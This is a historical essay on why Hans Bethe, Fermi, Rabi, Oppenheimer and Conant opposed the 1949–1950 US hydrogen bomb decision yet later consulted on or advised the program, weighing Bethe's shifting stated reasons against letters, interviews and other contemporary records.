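# Physicists who joined the hydrogen bomb effort while opposing it

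## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949 and 1950

The hydrogen bomb is a nuclear weapon that gets much of its energy from fusing light atomic nuclei and needs an atomic bomb to set it off. President Harry Truman ordered American work on it to proceed in January 1950, and the United States tested the first full-scale device, Mike, at Enewetak atoll in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. Most of the scientists who advised the government on nuclear weapons had opposed the project, but several of them, and some of their university colleagues, later helped with it. The best documented case is that of Hans Bethe, a German-born theoretical physicist at Cornell University who had led the theoretical division of the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Bethe turned down an invitation to join the project in the autumn of 1949, argued against the weapon in print the next spring, and later worked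 on it.

Whether such people had good reasons depends a good deal on what exactly they had opposed and what exactly they then joined.

### Fission and fusion

An atomic bomb, or fission bomb, gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Bethe (1950), in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, explained why this reaction is comparatively easy to start. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it, and even a slow neutron can enter. Temperature hardly matters, but there must be enough material in one lump (more than the critical mass) for the neutrons to multiply.

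Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones. The nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they must collide at great speed to fuse, and the only practical way to make them do so is to heat the whole mass. The sun does this at about twenty million degrees, but it burns only 1 per cent of its hydrogen in a billion years. A bomb has millionths of a second before radiation carries the heat away, so its designers want the fuels that react fastest, the heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. Deuterium is plentiful and cheap to separate from ordinary hydrogen. Tritium ignites more easily but has to be made in reactors that could otherwise be making plutonium. Even these fuels need temperatures that, in 1949, only a fission bomb could produce on earth. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons work from 1947, called the fission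 bomb a "match" in a memorandum that its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent to Truman (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*).

A hydrogen bomb's explosive power has no theoretical upper limit because of its fuel. Builders of fission bombs have to keep the material from forming a critical mass before firing, which gets harder as the amount increases, and the material cost hundreds of dollars a gram. Deuterium cost cents a gram and does nothing until it is heated. If a design can ignite part of the deuterium and the burning spreads, adding more deuterium makes a bigger explosion. The practical limit is the weight an aircraft can carry, though a ship could carry far more.

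Damage grows more slowly than energy. Bethe considered a bomb with a thousand times the energy of the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The radius of severe blast damage grows as the cube root of the energy, so it would increase from one mile to ten, and the area inside it would grow a hundredfold. The range of the heat flash grows faster, roughly as the square root of the energy, and the flash would cause lethal burns at twenty miles or more. One such bomb could destroy almost all of greater New York or Moscow.

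All of this assumed that a fission bomb could ignite the fusion fuel, which nobody could show in 1949. In the design then under discussion, later known as the classical Super, a fission bomb would heat liquid deuterium, with some tritium to help it ignite, until the deuterium burned by itself. This was the weapon people meant when they argued about "the Super" in 1949, before calculations made in 1950 cast serious doubt on the design.

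### From slow research to a crash program

By 1949, the idea of a hydrogen bomb was seven years old. Enrico Fermi, the Italian-born Nobel laureate whose physics underlay much of the wartime bomb project, had discussed it over lunch in early 1942 with Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist who became the weapon's most persistent advocate. Other physicists' views were much less constant. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, reject the familiar story of two fixed camps, and their chronology supports them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, favoured postwar work on the hydrogen bomb in 1944, opposed it in September 1945, and supported a slow program from 1947. Fermi's views changed in much the same way. Physicists usually changed their minds because of relations with the Soviet Union, particularly the failure of the American plan for international control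 of atomic energy at the end of 1946.

Work on the Super was very slow between 1947 and 1949. Teller later counted three senior physicists who had worked on it in those years, one for eight months, one for about two and one for a single month. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, had a depleted staff and better prospects in improving fission bombs. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay written in 1954, Bethe (1982) made a technical obstacle central to his account. The necessary calculations were too complex for any computer of the time, so the theorists spent these years preparing problems for machines that did not yet exist.

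On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris, and in September Truman (1949) told the public. Physicists had expected a Soviet bomb about five years after Hiroshima, and it came after four, but it still shocked Washington. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, called for an effort on the Super comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. People came to call this a crash program, which meant committing money, staff and reactor time on a wartime scale to a weapon that existed only as incomplete calculations. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez independently reached the same conclusion as Strauss. They flew to Los Alamos to consult Teller, and within days were urging such a program on Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on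 atomic energy. Teller meanwhile began recruiting, with Bethe near the top of his list.

### The advice of 30 October 1949

The AEC put the question to its General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should refrain.

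The committee had no settled view when it met. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, though he disliked relying on it to keep the peace. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, firmly opposed it on moral grounds, and several of those involved later credited him with persuading the others. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Fermi said on the Saturday that one had to explore the weapon and could still ask afterwards whether to use it. Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, thought that the government would go ahead whatever the committee advised, and that the only question was who would be willing to join in. By Sunday Fermi and Rabi had both signed a statement against starting work on the weapon.

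In the part of their report on which all eight agreed, the General Advisory Committee (1949) refused to endorse high-priority development, though they thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They warned that only building and exploding a device could prove that it worked, and that many tests might be needed to be sure that it did not. They were also troubled that the weapon was too large to use only on military targets, so using it would carry the policy of killing civilian populations much further than the atomic bomb had. They objected to this weapon in particular, and also recommended expanding the production of fission material, designing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing with the booster, a fission bomb that a small amount of fusion makes more powerful.

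The members disagreed over how binding the refusal should be. Six of them (Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Cyril Smith, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley) signed an annex that said such a bomb "should never be produced". They wanted the United States to renounce it whatever the Soviet Union did, partly as an example to the world. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the United States could answer an attack with comparable effect using its existing atomic bombs. At a government loyalty hearing in 1954, excerpted in *Time*'s *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the signers had opposed the program itself and not merely a crash version of it. He added that the members had told the AEC their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

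Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate annex. Its language was if anything harsher, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but its proposal was conditional. They wanted the United States to announce that it thought it wrong to begin developing the weapon, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build such weapons either. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test its bomb and others would very probably detect the test. Galison and Bernstein point out that if renunciation depended on Soviet restraint, a Soviet program would presumably be a reason for an American one. Fermi and Rabi never explained why it would be, given that they too considered atomic bombs sufficient for retaliation. Whether a signer who later helped had gone back on his word depends partly on which annex he had signed.

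### The AEC vote and Truman's two orders

The AEC commissioners split 3–2 on 9 November. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super at that time. Smyth argued in part that a decision not to proceed is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

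All five did agree on a number of premises. They told Truman that an all-out program would need the support of the scientific community, and they doubted it could get this support unless leading scientists understood and backed the policy behind it. If they were right, a physicist's decision to join or stay away mattered to the program as well as to his own conscience.

Support for the bomb grew over the next two months. McMahon wrote to Truman that he saw no moral difference between one Super that scorched a thousand square miles and 143 fission bombs that destroyed the same area. DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology, made a similar comparison but argued against the bomb. He estimated that about thirty atomic bombs could do a single Super's work on any realistic target. Each Super would use fissionable material and reactor time worth eight atomic bombs, and with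 other costs included, it would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed. He thought this advantage was too small to justify worsening the country's moral position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable".

Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson favoured the bomb, and Acheson's position was decisive. Acheson had heard Oppenheimer's case in private and could not see how setting an example would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm. On 31 January 1950 the committee recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, and Lilienthal reluctantly agreed. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting.

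In his brief public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said that he had directed the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He gave more specific instructions in a letter to Lilienthal that day, held in the *President's Secretary's Files* in the Truman papers. The AEC was to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, at a scale and pace that it would settle with the Department of Defense, and nobody was to release further official information without the president's approval. On paper, the January order was for an investigation, but few people understood it that way. Members of the House of Representatives cheered, and a poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent in favour and 18 per cent against.

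Truman issued a second order on 10 March 1950, five weeks after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, attended its 1946 conference on the Super, and passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The new order was secret and went further than the first. In it, Truman made the hydrogen bomb a matter of the highest urgency and told the AEC to prepare to produce it in quantity, although nobody had a design that worked. A physicist outside the government who was weighing an invitation that spring would have known about the January announcement but not the March order.

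### Ways of taking part

Lilienthal brought the January news to the GAC and wrote in his diary that the meeting was like a funeral party. Some members asked whether they should resign. He urged them to stay, and Oppenheimer needed extra persuading.

Physicists could be involved in the program without building anything by serving on the GAC. The committee met roughly every two months and questioned the laboratory about its progress. In July 1950, for instance, Oppenheimer wrote to Bradbury asking for an informal account of the laboratory's findings on the Super by September. Members could not give orders, but they advised the AEC on what to pursue.

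Few senior physicists wanted to work on the hydrogen bomb full time. Kenneth Ford joined the effort in 1950 as a 24-year-old graduate student. In the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015), he recalled that most of his elders felt they had done their share in the war, preferred their own research, or found the weapon unimportant or odious. He could name only three senior recruits from outside Los Alamos: Teller, on leave from the University of Chicago; John Wheeler of Princeton, who broke off a fellowship year in France; and Lothar Nordheim, who took two years away from Duke University. The rest of the team came from the existing Los Alamos staff and from people about as young as Ford.

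Consultants kept their university posts and came to Los Alamos for a summer or a few weeks at a time to work on the problems the staff found hardest. Ford lists only Fermi, Bethe and the mathematician John von Neumann, but even a few weeks of Fermi's time could decide whether a line of work was worth pursuing. The roles could also overlap. Fermi signed the annex against the Super as a GAC member, and the following summer he did calculations on the Super at Los Alamos.

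In March 1950 the AEC barred its employees, including consulting scientists, from publicly discussing even the unclassified technical aspects of thermonuclear weapons. It later modified the ban, but that spring the restriction gave opponents who wanted to keep arguing in public a reason not to join the effort.

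## Why Hans Bethe refused to work on the bomb and then returned to Los Alamos

Bethe was an obvious recruit for Teller. In 1939 he had worked out how stars get their energy by turning hydrogen into helium, research that later won him the Nobel Prize, and few physicists understood fusion better. He had also worked on the hydrogen bomb before. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered Bethe, Teller and other theorists at Berkeley to study the atomic bomb. Garwin and Gottfried (2005) write in *Hans in War and Peace* that the group soon concluded that a fission weapon posed no problem in principle, given enough material, and spent much of its time on a fusion weapon instead. Galison and Bernstein report that none of the wartime Los Alamos scientists, Bethe included, expressed moral doubts about this research, so his objection in 1949 was new.

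Bethe had refused to join a weapons project once before, for a practical reason. For months he turned down invitations to work on the atomic bomb because he thought nobody could produce enough uranium in time to affect the war. He changed his mind in 1942, after he saw Fermi's progress towards a chain reaction in Chicago. In 1949 he objected mainly to what the hydrogen bomb would do, and evidence that the bomb would work could not answer that objection as easily.

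### Teller's visit and the refusal

In October 1949 Teller travelled to Cornell, in Ithaca, New York, and asked Bethe to return to Los Alamos full time. Their close friendship had cooled during the war, when Teller declined to take charge of calculations that Bethe's division needed. Bethe wrote in 1954 that Teller's invitation had given him "the greatest misgivings", but he did not refuse at once. Alvarez recalled Teller saying that month that they could count on Bethe, and on 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that Bethe was seriously considering a full-time return.

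Around the middle of the month, Bethe and Teller went to see Oppenheimer in Princeton. Bethe described the meeting to the historian Martin Sherwin in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*. Oppenheimer showed them a letter in which Conant flatly opposed the bomb. Bethe left unsure where Oppenheimer stood, but Teller was sure that Oppenheimer was against it and told Bethe that he, Bethe, would now refuse to take part. Bethe insisted to Sherwin that he had made his decision independently of anything Oppenheimer said, a sensitive point because supporters of the bomb later accused Oppenheimer of discouraging people from working on it.

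Bethe's friends seem to have had more effect on him. After the Princeton meeting he talked with Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born theorist, and George Placzek, a Czech émigré who had once collaborated with Teller. They tried to imagine a war fought with hydrogen bombs, and Bethe concluded that even if the United States won, the world left afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve. "We would lose the things we were fighting for," he said, as quoted in PBS's *Scientists and Mathematicians in America*. He telephoned Teller and declined.

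On 31 October Bethe wrote to Weisskopf that their talk had been "most wholesome" and that he felt much better for it. He gave his friends a good deal of the credit for his decision. The letter is better evidence than anything he said decades later, because he wrote it within days of deciding. The dates also fit this account, since Oppenheimer thought on 21 October that Bethe might still join, and a week later Bethe was arguing against the bomb in Washington.

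The GAC called Bethe as a witness on Friday 28 October, the first day of its meeting. Galison and Bernstein record that he stressed the technical difficulties. Bethe told Sherwin that the members mainly wanted to know whether the bomb could be built. He said he had probably called this uncertain and had then volunteered the view that the country should not build it. He also agreed with Sherwin that he would have given the bomb roughly an even chance of success within five years, which is close to the estimate in the committee's report. If he remembered this correctly, he thought the bomb might well succeed when he refused to work on it.

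Bethe kept his opposition private for the next three months. Some opponents of the bomb wanted an open debate, but he feared that a public controversy would push the Soviet Union into a race.

### Public opposition and its exceptions

Truman's announcement on 31 January 1950 made that caution pointless, and Bethe spoke out almost immediately. Garwin and Gottfried note that the official orders to keep quiet did not bind him because he was not a government employee and had dissociated himself from the project.

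On 3 February, at the end of an American Physical Society meeting in New York, Bethe and eleven other prominent physicists, including Weisskopf, issued a statement on the bomb. They called it "a means of extermination of whole populations" and wrote that using it would betray all standards of morality. They asked the United States to pledge not to use the bomb first. This request was much more modest than the GAC's, because the government could have made the pledge and gone on building the weapon as a deterrent or for retaliation.

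Nine days later Bethe appeared on Eleanor Roosevelt's television program with Einstein, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal. He argued that an army could still use atomic bombs against military targets, whereas a hydrogen bomb could only destroy civilian populations wholesale. Americans disliked the Soviet system for its methods, he said, and he asked whether they should defend their own values by obliterating every Russian city. The only reason he saw for developing the bomb was that the Soviet Union might perfect it first and force the United States to surrender by threatening to use it. At the very least, he wanted the government to promise not to use it first. Truman watched the program and, according to Lilienthal's diary, remarked that the country needed the ideas of such great intellects but had to balance them with other kinds of people.

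On 14 February Bethe wrote to Bradbury at Los Alamos. He called developing the weapon "morally wrong and unwise for our national security" and said that he would take no further part in discussions about it, though his decision might change if war broke out. In a letter to Weisskopf the same day, he sounded ready to campaign against it. He wrote that the opposition was going well and that Oppenheimer agreed they must keep the issue alive. Bethe planned an article for *Scientific American* and hoped to place another in the *Atlantic Monthly*. Weisskopf, who had seen a draft by early March, thanked him for its argument about ends and means.

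*Scientific American* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* both published Bethe on the hydrogen bomb in April. Garwin and von Hippel (2005), in *In Memoriam*, quote the central moral passage. Bethe began with the usual case for the bomb, that the Soviet Union denied every human value Americans cherished and that Americans must use any weapon, however terrible, to prevent Soviet domination of the world. Its supporters often added that it was better to lose one's life than one's liberty. Bethe agreed, but argued that a war with hydrogen bombs did not offer that choice, since it would cost "not only many lives but all our liberties and human values as well". He thought the loss would be so thorough that nobody could foresee when people would recover.

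Bethe's argument is strong because he accepts his opponents' values and disputes only what the weapon could achieve. But it is an argument against fighting a war with hydrogen bombs, and a supporter of the program could have accepted all of it and replied that the bomb's purpose was to prevent such a war. Bethe had partly conceded this on television. If a Soviet monopoly would force America to surrender, America had a reason to own the bomb even if it never used it.

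His reservation about war is harder to reconcile with the article. If fighting with these bombs would destroy whatever the war was meant to protect, the outbreak of a war seems a poor reason to start making them. Perhaps he was thinking of the same danger of surrender, which would be more pressing for a country already at war. Or he may have meant only that he would not stand aside in wartime. In 1940 he had looked for military work before anyone asked him to. The passages from 1950 that Galison and Bernstein quote do not show what he meant.

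So Bethe's refusal was conditional from the start. In this he was closer to Fermi and Rabi than to the GAC majority, and he still defended their plan for a mutual pledge in his 1954 essay. Galison and Bernstein go further and say that, even while he opposed the bomb, he had made it clear he would support work on it if the Soviet Union might get it first.

In March 1950 Strauss planned to win Bethe over by showing him parts of the confession of Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy who had worked in Bethe's division during the war. In the words of FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, Strauss believed that this "would straighten Bethe out" and have a healthy effect on other physicists. At the end of the month Bradbury told the AEC that one of his clearest difficulties in recruiting was the lack of enthusiasm of Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf and the people they influenced. Bethe confirmed to Bernstein in 1984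 that the Fuchs case had not changed his mind.

### Los Alamos in April and the war in June

Bethe visited Los Alamos around 1 April 1950 and tried to defend the GAC's October 1949 advice, but met "almost universal hostility". The entire laboratory seemed to him enthusiastic about the hydrogen bomb and was working on it at high speed. Less than two months earlier, he had promised Bradbury to stay out of all discussions of the weapon. Evidently he either thought the promise did not cover arguing against the weapon or found he could not stay silent once he was there.

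The visit shows that an opponent could do little at Los Alamos that spring by arguing from principle. The staff did not want to reopen a question that Truman had settled, but they would listen to Bethe on whether the bomb would work, which was still an open question. Nothing he wrote about the visit shows that he drew this conclusion in April, but he came back to the subject a few months later to work on the physics.

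War broke out in Korea in late June, and on 30 June Truman committed American ground troops. Many people expected a wider war to follow. Even the following March, John Wheeler privately put the chance of war by September 1951 at 40 per cent or more. Galison and Bernstein write that the fighting, along with a general fear of the Soviet Union, led Bethe and other holdouts to reluctantly agree to consult on the hydrogen bomb. They also mention China's entry into the war, five months after it began. By Bethe's own account he had already started work by then, so China's entry could at most have helped to keep him on the project.

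Bethe returned as a consultant and did not spend the whole summer on the work. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1993)*, he told the writer Richard Rhodes that he thought he had taught at a summer school in Seattle in July. In October he attended a meeting at Los Alamos as a guest and came away with an impression of what the GAC expected from the tests planned for the following spring. He later described himself as "rather closely associated with the program" in the months before the Teller–Ulam design of early 1951, which made the bomb look feasible.

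### Did he join in 1950 or 1951?

Accounts of when Bethe changed course differ, including his own. In the 1954 essay he wrote that he "started participating in thermonuclear work in the summer of 1950". *Hans A. Bethe*, a staff biography from Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly dates his joining to the outbreak of the Korean War. Galison and Bernstein agree that he began to consult after the war started, but they do not count this as joining. They write that "at last, Bethe joined the effort" only after describing the Teller–Ulam design.

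The accounts differ mostly over what counts as joining. In 1954, Bethe dated it from the day he began to work on thermonuclear problems. For Galison and Bernstein, a person has joined when he is trying to make the bomb succeed. The Los Alamos biography separates the two steps, with Bethe agreeing to take part in 1950 and dedicating himself to the work in 1951. Garwin and Gottfried give a similar account, in which he first worked on the project hoping to show that the bomb was impossible and then, after the spring of 1951, worked to make it a reality.

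In 1993, Rhodes reminded Bethe that he had been totally opposed to the hydrogen bomb in his *Scientific American* article, and asked how he had come to change. Bethe replied that the main reason was the Teller–Ulam invention of 1951. He therefore seems to have remembered starting work on the problem in the summer of 1950 and changing his mind in 1951. If so, he worked in the program for most of a year while still opposing it.

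Dating Bethe's involvement from 1950 is better for assessing what Los Alamos gained from him. The laboratory had his help from that summer, and a good theorist's calculations are useful to a program whatever he hopes they will show. It also had his name, which Bradbury had wanted for recruiting, and a young physicist who heard that Bethe was consulting might not have heard why. For judging Bethe's reasons, it is better to count from 1951, when he began to help build a weapon he expected to work.

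The second step was also quick. Teller and Ulam issued their first report on the new design on 9 March 1951. At the end of May, Bethe received a detailed plan of the laboratory's future program that featured the design prominently. He spent two weeks at Los Alamos in early June, and in mid-June he explained the design to the GAC and the AEC in Princeton. In October 1949 he had agonised, consulted his friends and telephoned his refusal. In the 1954 essay he describes no similar deliberation for 1951. He writes only that his hope of proving the bomb impossible was "no longer tenable", and that he cooperated with the program once it was technically sound. He was already a consultant by then, so he could continue without accepting a new invitation, while leaving would have meant a public break with people he had worked beside for a year.

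### The reasons he gave

Over more than forty years, Bethe gave five reasons for taking part, some of them long after the events they were meant to explain.

| Reason | When he stated it |
|---|---|
| He hoped to prove that nobody could make a hydrogen bomb | 1954, in his essay and in testimony at Oppenheimer's hearing |
| The country was at war | 14 February 1950, as a reservation in his letter to Bradbury; 1993, as a reason for his change of mind |
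| The Soviet Union might build the bomb | 12 February 1950, on television, as the only argument for developing it; 1954 and 1993, as a reason for his own work |
| Somebody else would do the work if he did not | 1968, in an interview |
| At Los Alamos he might be "a force for disarmament" | 1968, in the same interview |

The only evidence that Bethe hoped to prove the bomb impossible is his own word, given four years later, in 1954, but there is reason to believe him. The government was then questioning Oppenheimer's loyalty, partly over his attitude to the hydrogen bomb, so it was an awkward time for another physicist to admit that he had worked on the weapon hoping it would fail. The Los Alamos biography quotes a similar, undated remark that his "chief desire was to clinch the argument" that the bomb would not work. He reasoned that a proof would apply to the Soviet Union as much as to the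 United States and would make both safer. This was a good reason to join only if such a proof was within reach and would be convincing enough to stop two governments. The GAC had already warned in 1949 that it might take many tests to be sure the bomb did not work.

Bethe said less about the war, although the timing suggests that it influenced him. He had told Bradbury in February that war might change his decision, and he changed it that summer, after war broke out in June. Yet the published version of his 1954 essay does not mention Korea. In the 1993 interview, Rhodes recalled that Bethe had named Korea as an influence in an earlier conversation. Bethe said he had been about to mention it himself, but the conversation moved on before he explained how it had influenced him. The United States had no workable design for a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1950, so his work could not have affected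 the fighting in Korea. The war could have been a reason to return only if he saw it as the possible start of a longer and larger conflict, or if it had changed his view of what the Soviet Union might do.

Bethe gave the Soviet danger as a reason more consistently than any other. In the 1954 essay he called it the most compelling argument for the program and, in his opinion, the only valid one, and wrote that "once one is engaged in a race, one clearly must endeavor to win it". In 1993 he said the Teller–Ulam design was so good that he assumed Soviet physicists could find it too, and he thought it better for the United States to have the bomb first. Rhodes pressed him on this, because the objections in *Scientific American* had been moral and a technical invention does not answer a moral objection. Bethe agreed. He thought the bomb was no less bad for being feasible, and he would have been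 glad if nobody had ever made it. But the exception he had allowed on television in February 1950 now seemed to apply.

Bethe's own later writing weakened the case for this exception. In 1950 he feared that a Soviet monopoly could force the United States to surrender. In 1954 he considered what would have happened if only the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb, and concluded that the American position "would not be untenable". If his later judgment was right, the danger that drew him into the work was real, but the United States could have survived it.

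Bethe's two most quoted reasons for returning date from 1968. Garwin and von Hippel take them from a book by the historian Silvan Schweber. Bethe said, "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would," and that he had thought he might still be a force for disarmament if he were around Los Alamos. Together these form an insider argument, the claim that an opponent of a project does more good by joining it than by staying out. The first reason implies that his joining would do no harm, since the bomb would be built anyway, and the second that it might do some good.

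Bethe may not have reasoned this way in 1950. Neither reason appears in his letters to Bradbury and Weisskopf or in his television remarks, as Galison and Bernstein quote them. This is weak evidence, because he was explaining a refusal at the time and was unlikely to list arguments for joining. A letter from the summer of 1950, when he agreed to consult, would be much better evidence, but Galison and Bernstein do not cite one. They rely on his 1954 testimony even for his hope of proving the bomb impossible. His papers at Cornell or the files at Los Alamos may contain a document that shows what he was thinking that summer. Until one turns up, the two reasons are best treated as an explanation he gave eighteen years later.

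By 1968 Bethe had advised President Eisenhower and taken part in talks with the Soviet Union on banning nuclear tests, and he was about to become a leading critic of missile defence. This later career made the explanation attractive, and it would have been natural for him to read it back into his decision of 1950. He may equally have foreseen some of it. In February 1950 he and Oppenheimer had agreed on the need to keep the issue alive, so he was already thinking about how opponents of the bomb could remain effective after losing the argument. At that point, though, he was opposing the bomb from outside, in magazines and on television.

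Bethe's reasons also do not fit together perfectly. If somebody else would have done the same work as well and as soon, his taking part did little harm, but it also did little to settle whether the bomb was possible. If his ability made a real difference to the search for a disproof, it presumably also made a difference to the design once a workable one was found. His hope of being a force for disarmament depends instead on whether officials listened more to a physicist who had helped with the bomb than to one who had refused, and on whether he used that influence effectively.

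Bethe was not entirely satisfied with the argument himself. In the same interview he said it had seemed "quite logical", then added, "But sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist." A more consistent idealist would have had to refuse without exceptions. Bethe had refused in October 1949, but by the following February he had told Bradbury that war might change his mind and told a television audience that a Soviet bomb would be a reason to build an American one. He was acting on these exceptions when he went back to Los Alamos.

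## Other opponents who helped, and some who refused

Bethe explained himself more often than the other opponents of the hydrogen bomb who went on to help with it. Fermi, Rabi, Oppenheimer and Conant had all signed the GAC's advice against the weapon, and all four stayed involved with the program after Truman overruled them. What they did is fairly clear, but their reasons are harder to establish because the evidence comes mostly from diaries, other people's memories and the defence Oppenheimer wrote in 1954, when the government questioned his loyalty.

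### Fermi and Rabi

Fermi was the first person Teller tried to recruit in the autumn of 1949. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories, an online archive, that Fermi had just returned from abroad and already knew the technical details. Fermi answered that he hoped the hydrogen bomb would not work, and that everyone, including the Soviets, would be happier if it did not. He said Teller could try it, but he would not work on it himself.

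Teller told this story many years later, and he simplified at least part of it. He remembered Bethe agreeing at once to come to Los Alamos, but Bethe was still undecided in late October. Teller's account of Fermi does fit Lilienthal's diary, which records Fermi telling the GAC that one had to explore the weapon. Fermi apparently wanted somebody to find out whether the bomb was possible, and hoped it would prove impossible.

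Fermi's term on the GAC ended in the summer of 1950. He went to Los Alamos and worked with Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician there, on whether deuterium would keep burning once a fission bomb had heated it. Galison and Bernstein cite a Los Alamos report on thermonuclear reactions dated 26 September 1950. Fermi also attended the Princeton meeting of June 1951 at which the GAC and the AEC heard about the Teller–Ulam design. That autumn Teller wanted Fermi, Bethe or Oppenheimer to take charge of the hydrogen bomb work, but Fermi was not available.

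Galison and Bernstein quote no explanation from Fermi for doing what he had told Teller he would not do. He died in November 1954, before most of his colleagues wrote their recollections. He had already changed his mind about the bomb several times. In October 1944 he recommended developing it in peacetime. In September 1945 he joined Oppenheimer, Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton in advising against it, saying they would prefer defeat in war to victory through such a human disaster. By early 1947 he was urging work on it again. In December 1949, when he was again opposed, he also argued to Oppenheimer on practical grounds that atomic bombs were more selective and flexible, and that hydrogen bombs would not add much to the damage the United States could already do.

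The annex Fermi wrote with Rabi left him some room to work on the bomb, because Washington never made the offer to other countries that they had proposed. He may have decided that the proposal had failed and that he was free to help, or he may have seen his calculations as the exploration he had accepted all along. Both explanations are guesses, and neither implies that he thought he could do more good inside the program than outside it. In 1954, when two journalists accused Los Alamos of resisting the bomb, he publicly defended the laboratory, saying that perhaps 95 per cent of the development had taken place there.

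Rabi worked on the bomb nearer home, as a consultant to Project Matterhorn B at Princeton (the B stood for bomb). Wheeler set up the project in the spring of 1951 because too few theorists would move to New Mexico. Its members calculated whether particular bomb designs were feasible. Rabi later succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the GAC.

Rabi's reasons for consulting are as obscure as Fermi's. Since their annex had made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, Rabi could have thought that a Soviet hydrogen bomb program released him, but he had no proof of one. As late as August 1952, even Teller, who was quick to see Soviet progress, conceded that the Russians had given no evidence of possessing an effective thermonuclear weapon. Rabi's belief in October 1949 that the government would go ahead whatever the GAC advised may explain his decision better. Anyone who believed that would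 have expected his refusal to deprive the program of one consultant and change nothing else.

In August 1953, after the Soviet Union announced a thermonuclear test, Rabi, then chairman of the GAC, warned Strauss that it was not safe to assume the Soviets were progressing more slowly than the Americans. He thought that better designs and more fissionable material would not solve the problem and that the government needed to reconsider its basic policy, though he had no plan to offer. In a 1976 interview he regretted how little the bomb's opponents had done before the decision. The GAC's members had gone home straight after their October 1949 meeting, while the bomb's supporters lobbied in Washington.

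### Why Oppenheimer and Conant did not resign

Oppenheimer and Conant had signed the unconditional annex, so neither could easily say that a Soviet program changed the question.

Conant's objection was mainly moral, but he also expected the weapon to do military harm. He wanted larger conventional forces in Europe, supported by small atomic weapons, and feared that the hydrogen bomb would look like a sufficient answer to the Soviet atomic bomb. He had already been through one such project, and at the October meeting he complained that he was seeing the same film for the second time, "and a punk one".

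Oppenheimer's main reason, according to Alvarez's testimony as excerpted in Time, was that if the United States built a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union would build one too. Later evidence counts against this. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Marshall Rosenbluth's Interview* (1994), Rosenbluth, a former student of Teller's, described asking a Soviet official whether the American debate of 1950 had influenced the Soviet program. The official said that they had been working as hard as they could and that nothing the Americans did mattered. Rosenbluth called him a "drunken bureaucrat", so he is not an ideal witness. But Rhodes, the interviewer, dated the first Soviet document on the subject to 1946 and the start of serious work to 1948. If those dates are right, American restraint in 1949 would have come too late to prevent a Soviet program from starting, though it might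 still have helped to stop one before a test, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

On the day of Truman's announcement, Lilienthal urged the GAC's members to stay. He wrote in his diary that resignations "would be very bad", though he expected several members to leave soon because they felt the decision had damaged their standing.

In some versions of the story, Secretary of State Acheson asked Oppenheimer and Conant not to resign. Galison and Bernstein name only Lilienthal, citing his diary, a contemporary record. Without a similar record, the Acheson story should count as no more than possible, though he could well have made such a request. He and Oppenheimer had been friends since they worked together on international control in 1946, and public resignations would have embarrassed an administration that he had just advised to go ahead.

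In March 1954, replying to the government's charges, Oppenheimer (1954) wrote in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* that his opposition had ended "once and for all" when the president announced his decision. He also wrote that he had never urged anyone not to work on the bomb. By law, the GAC advised the AEC, which made the decisions. On this view, an adviser who loses a policy argument goes on advising, much as a civil servant would.

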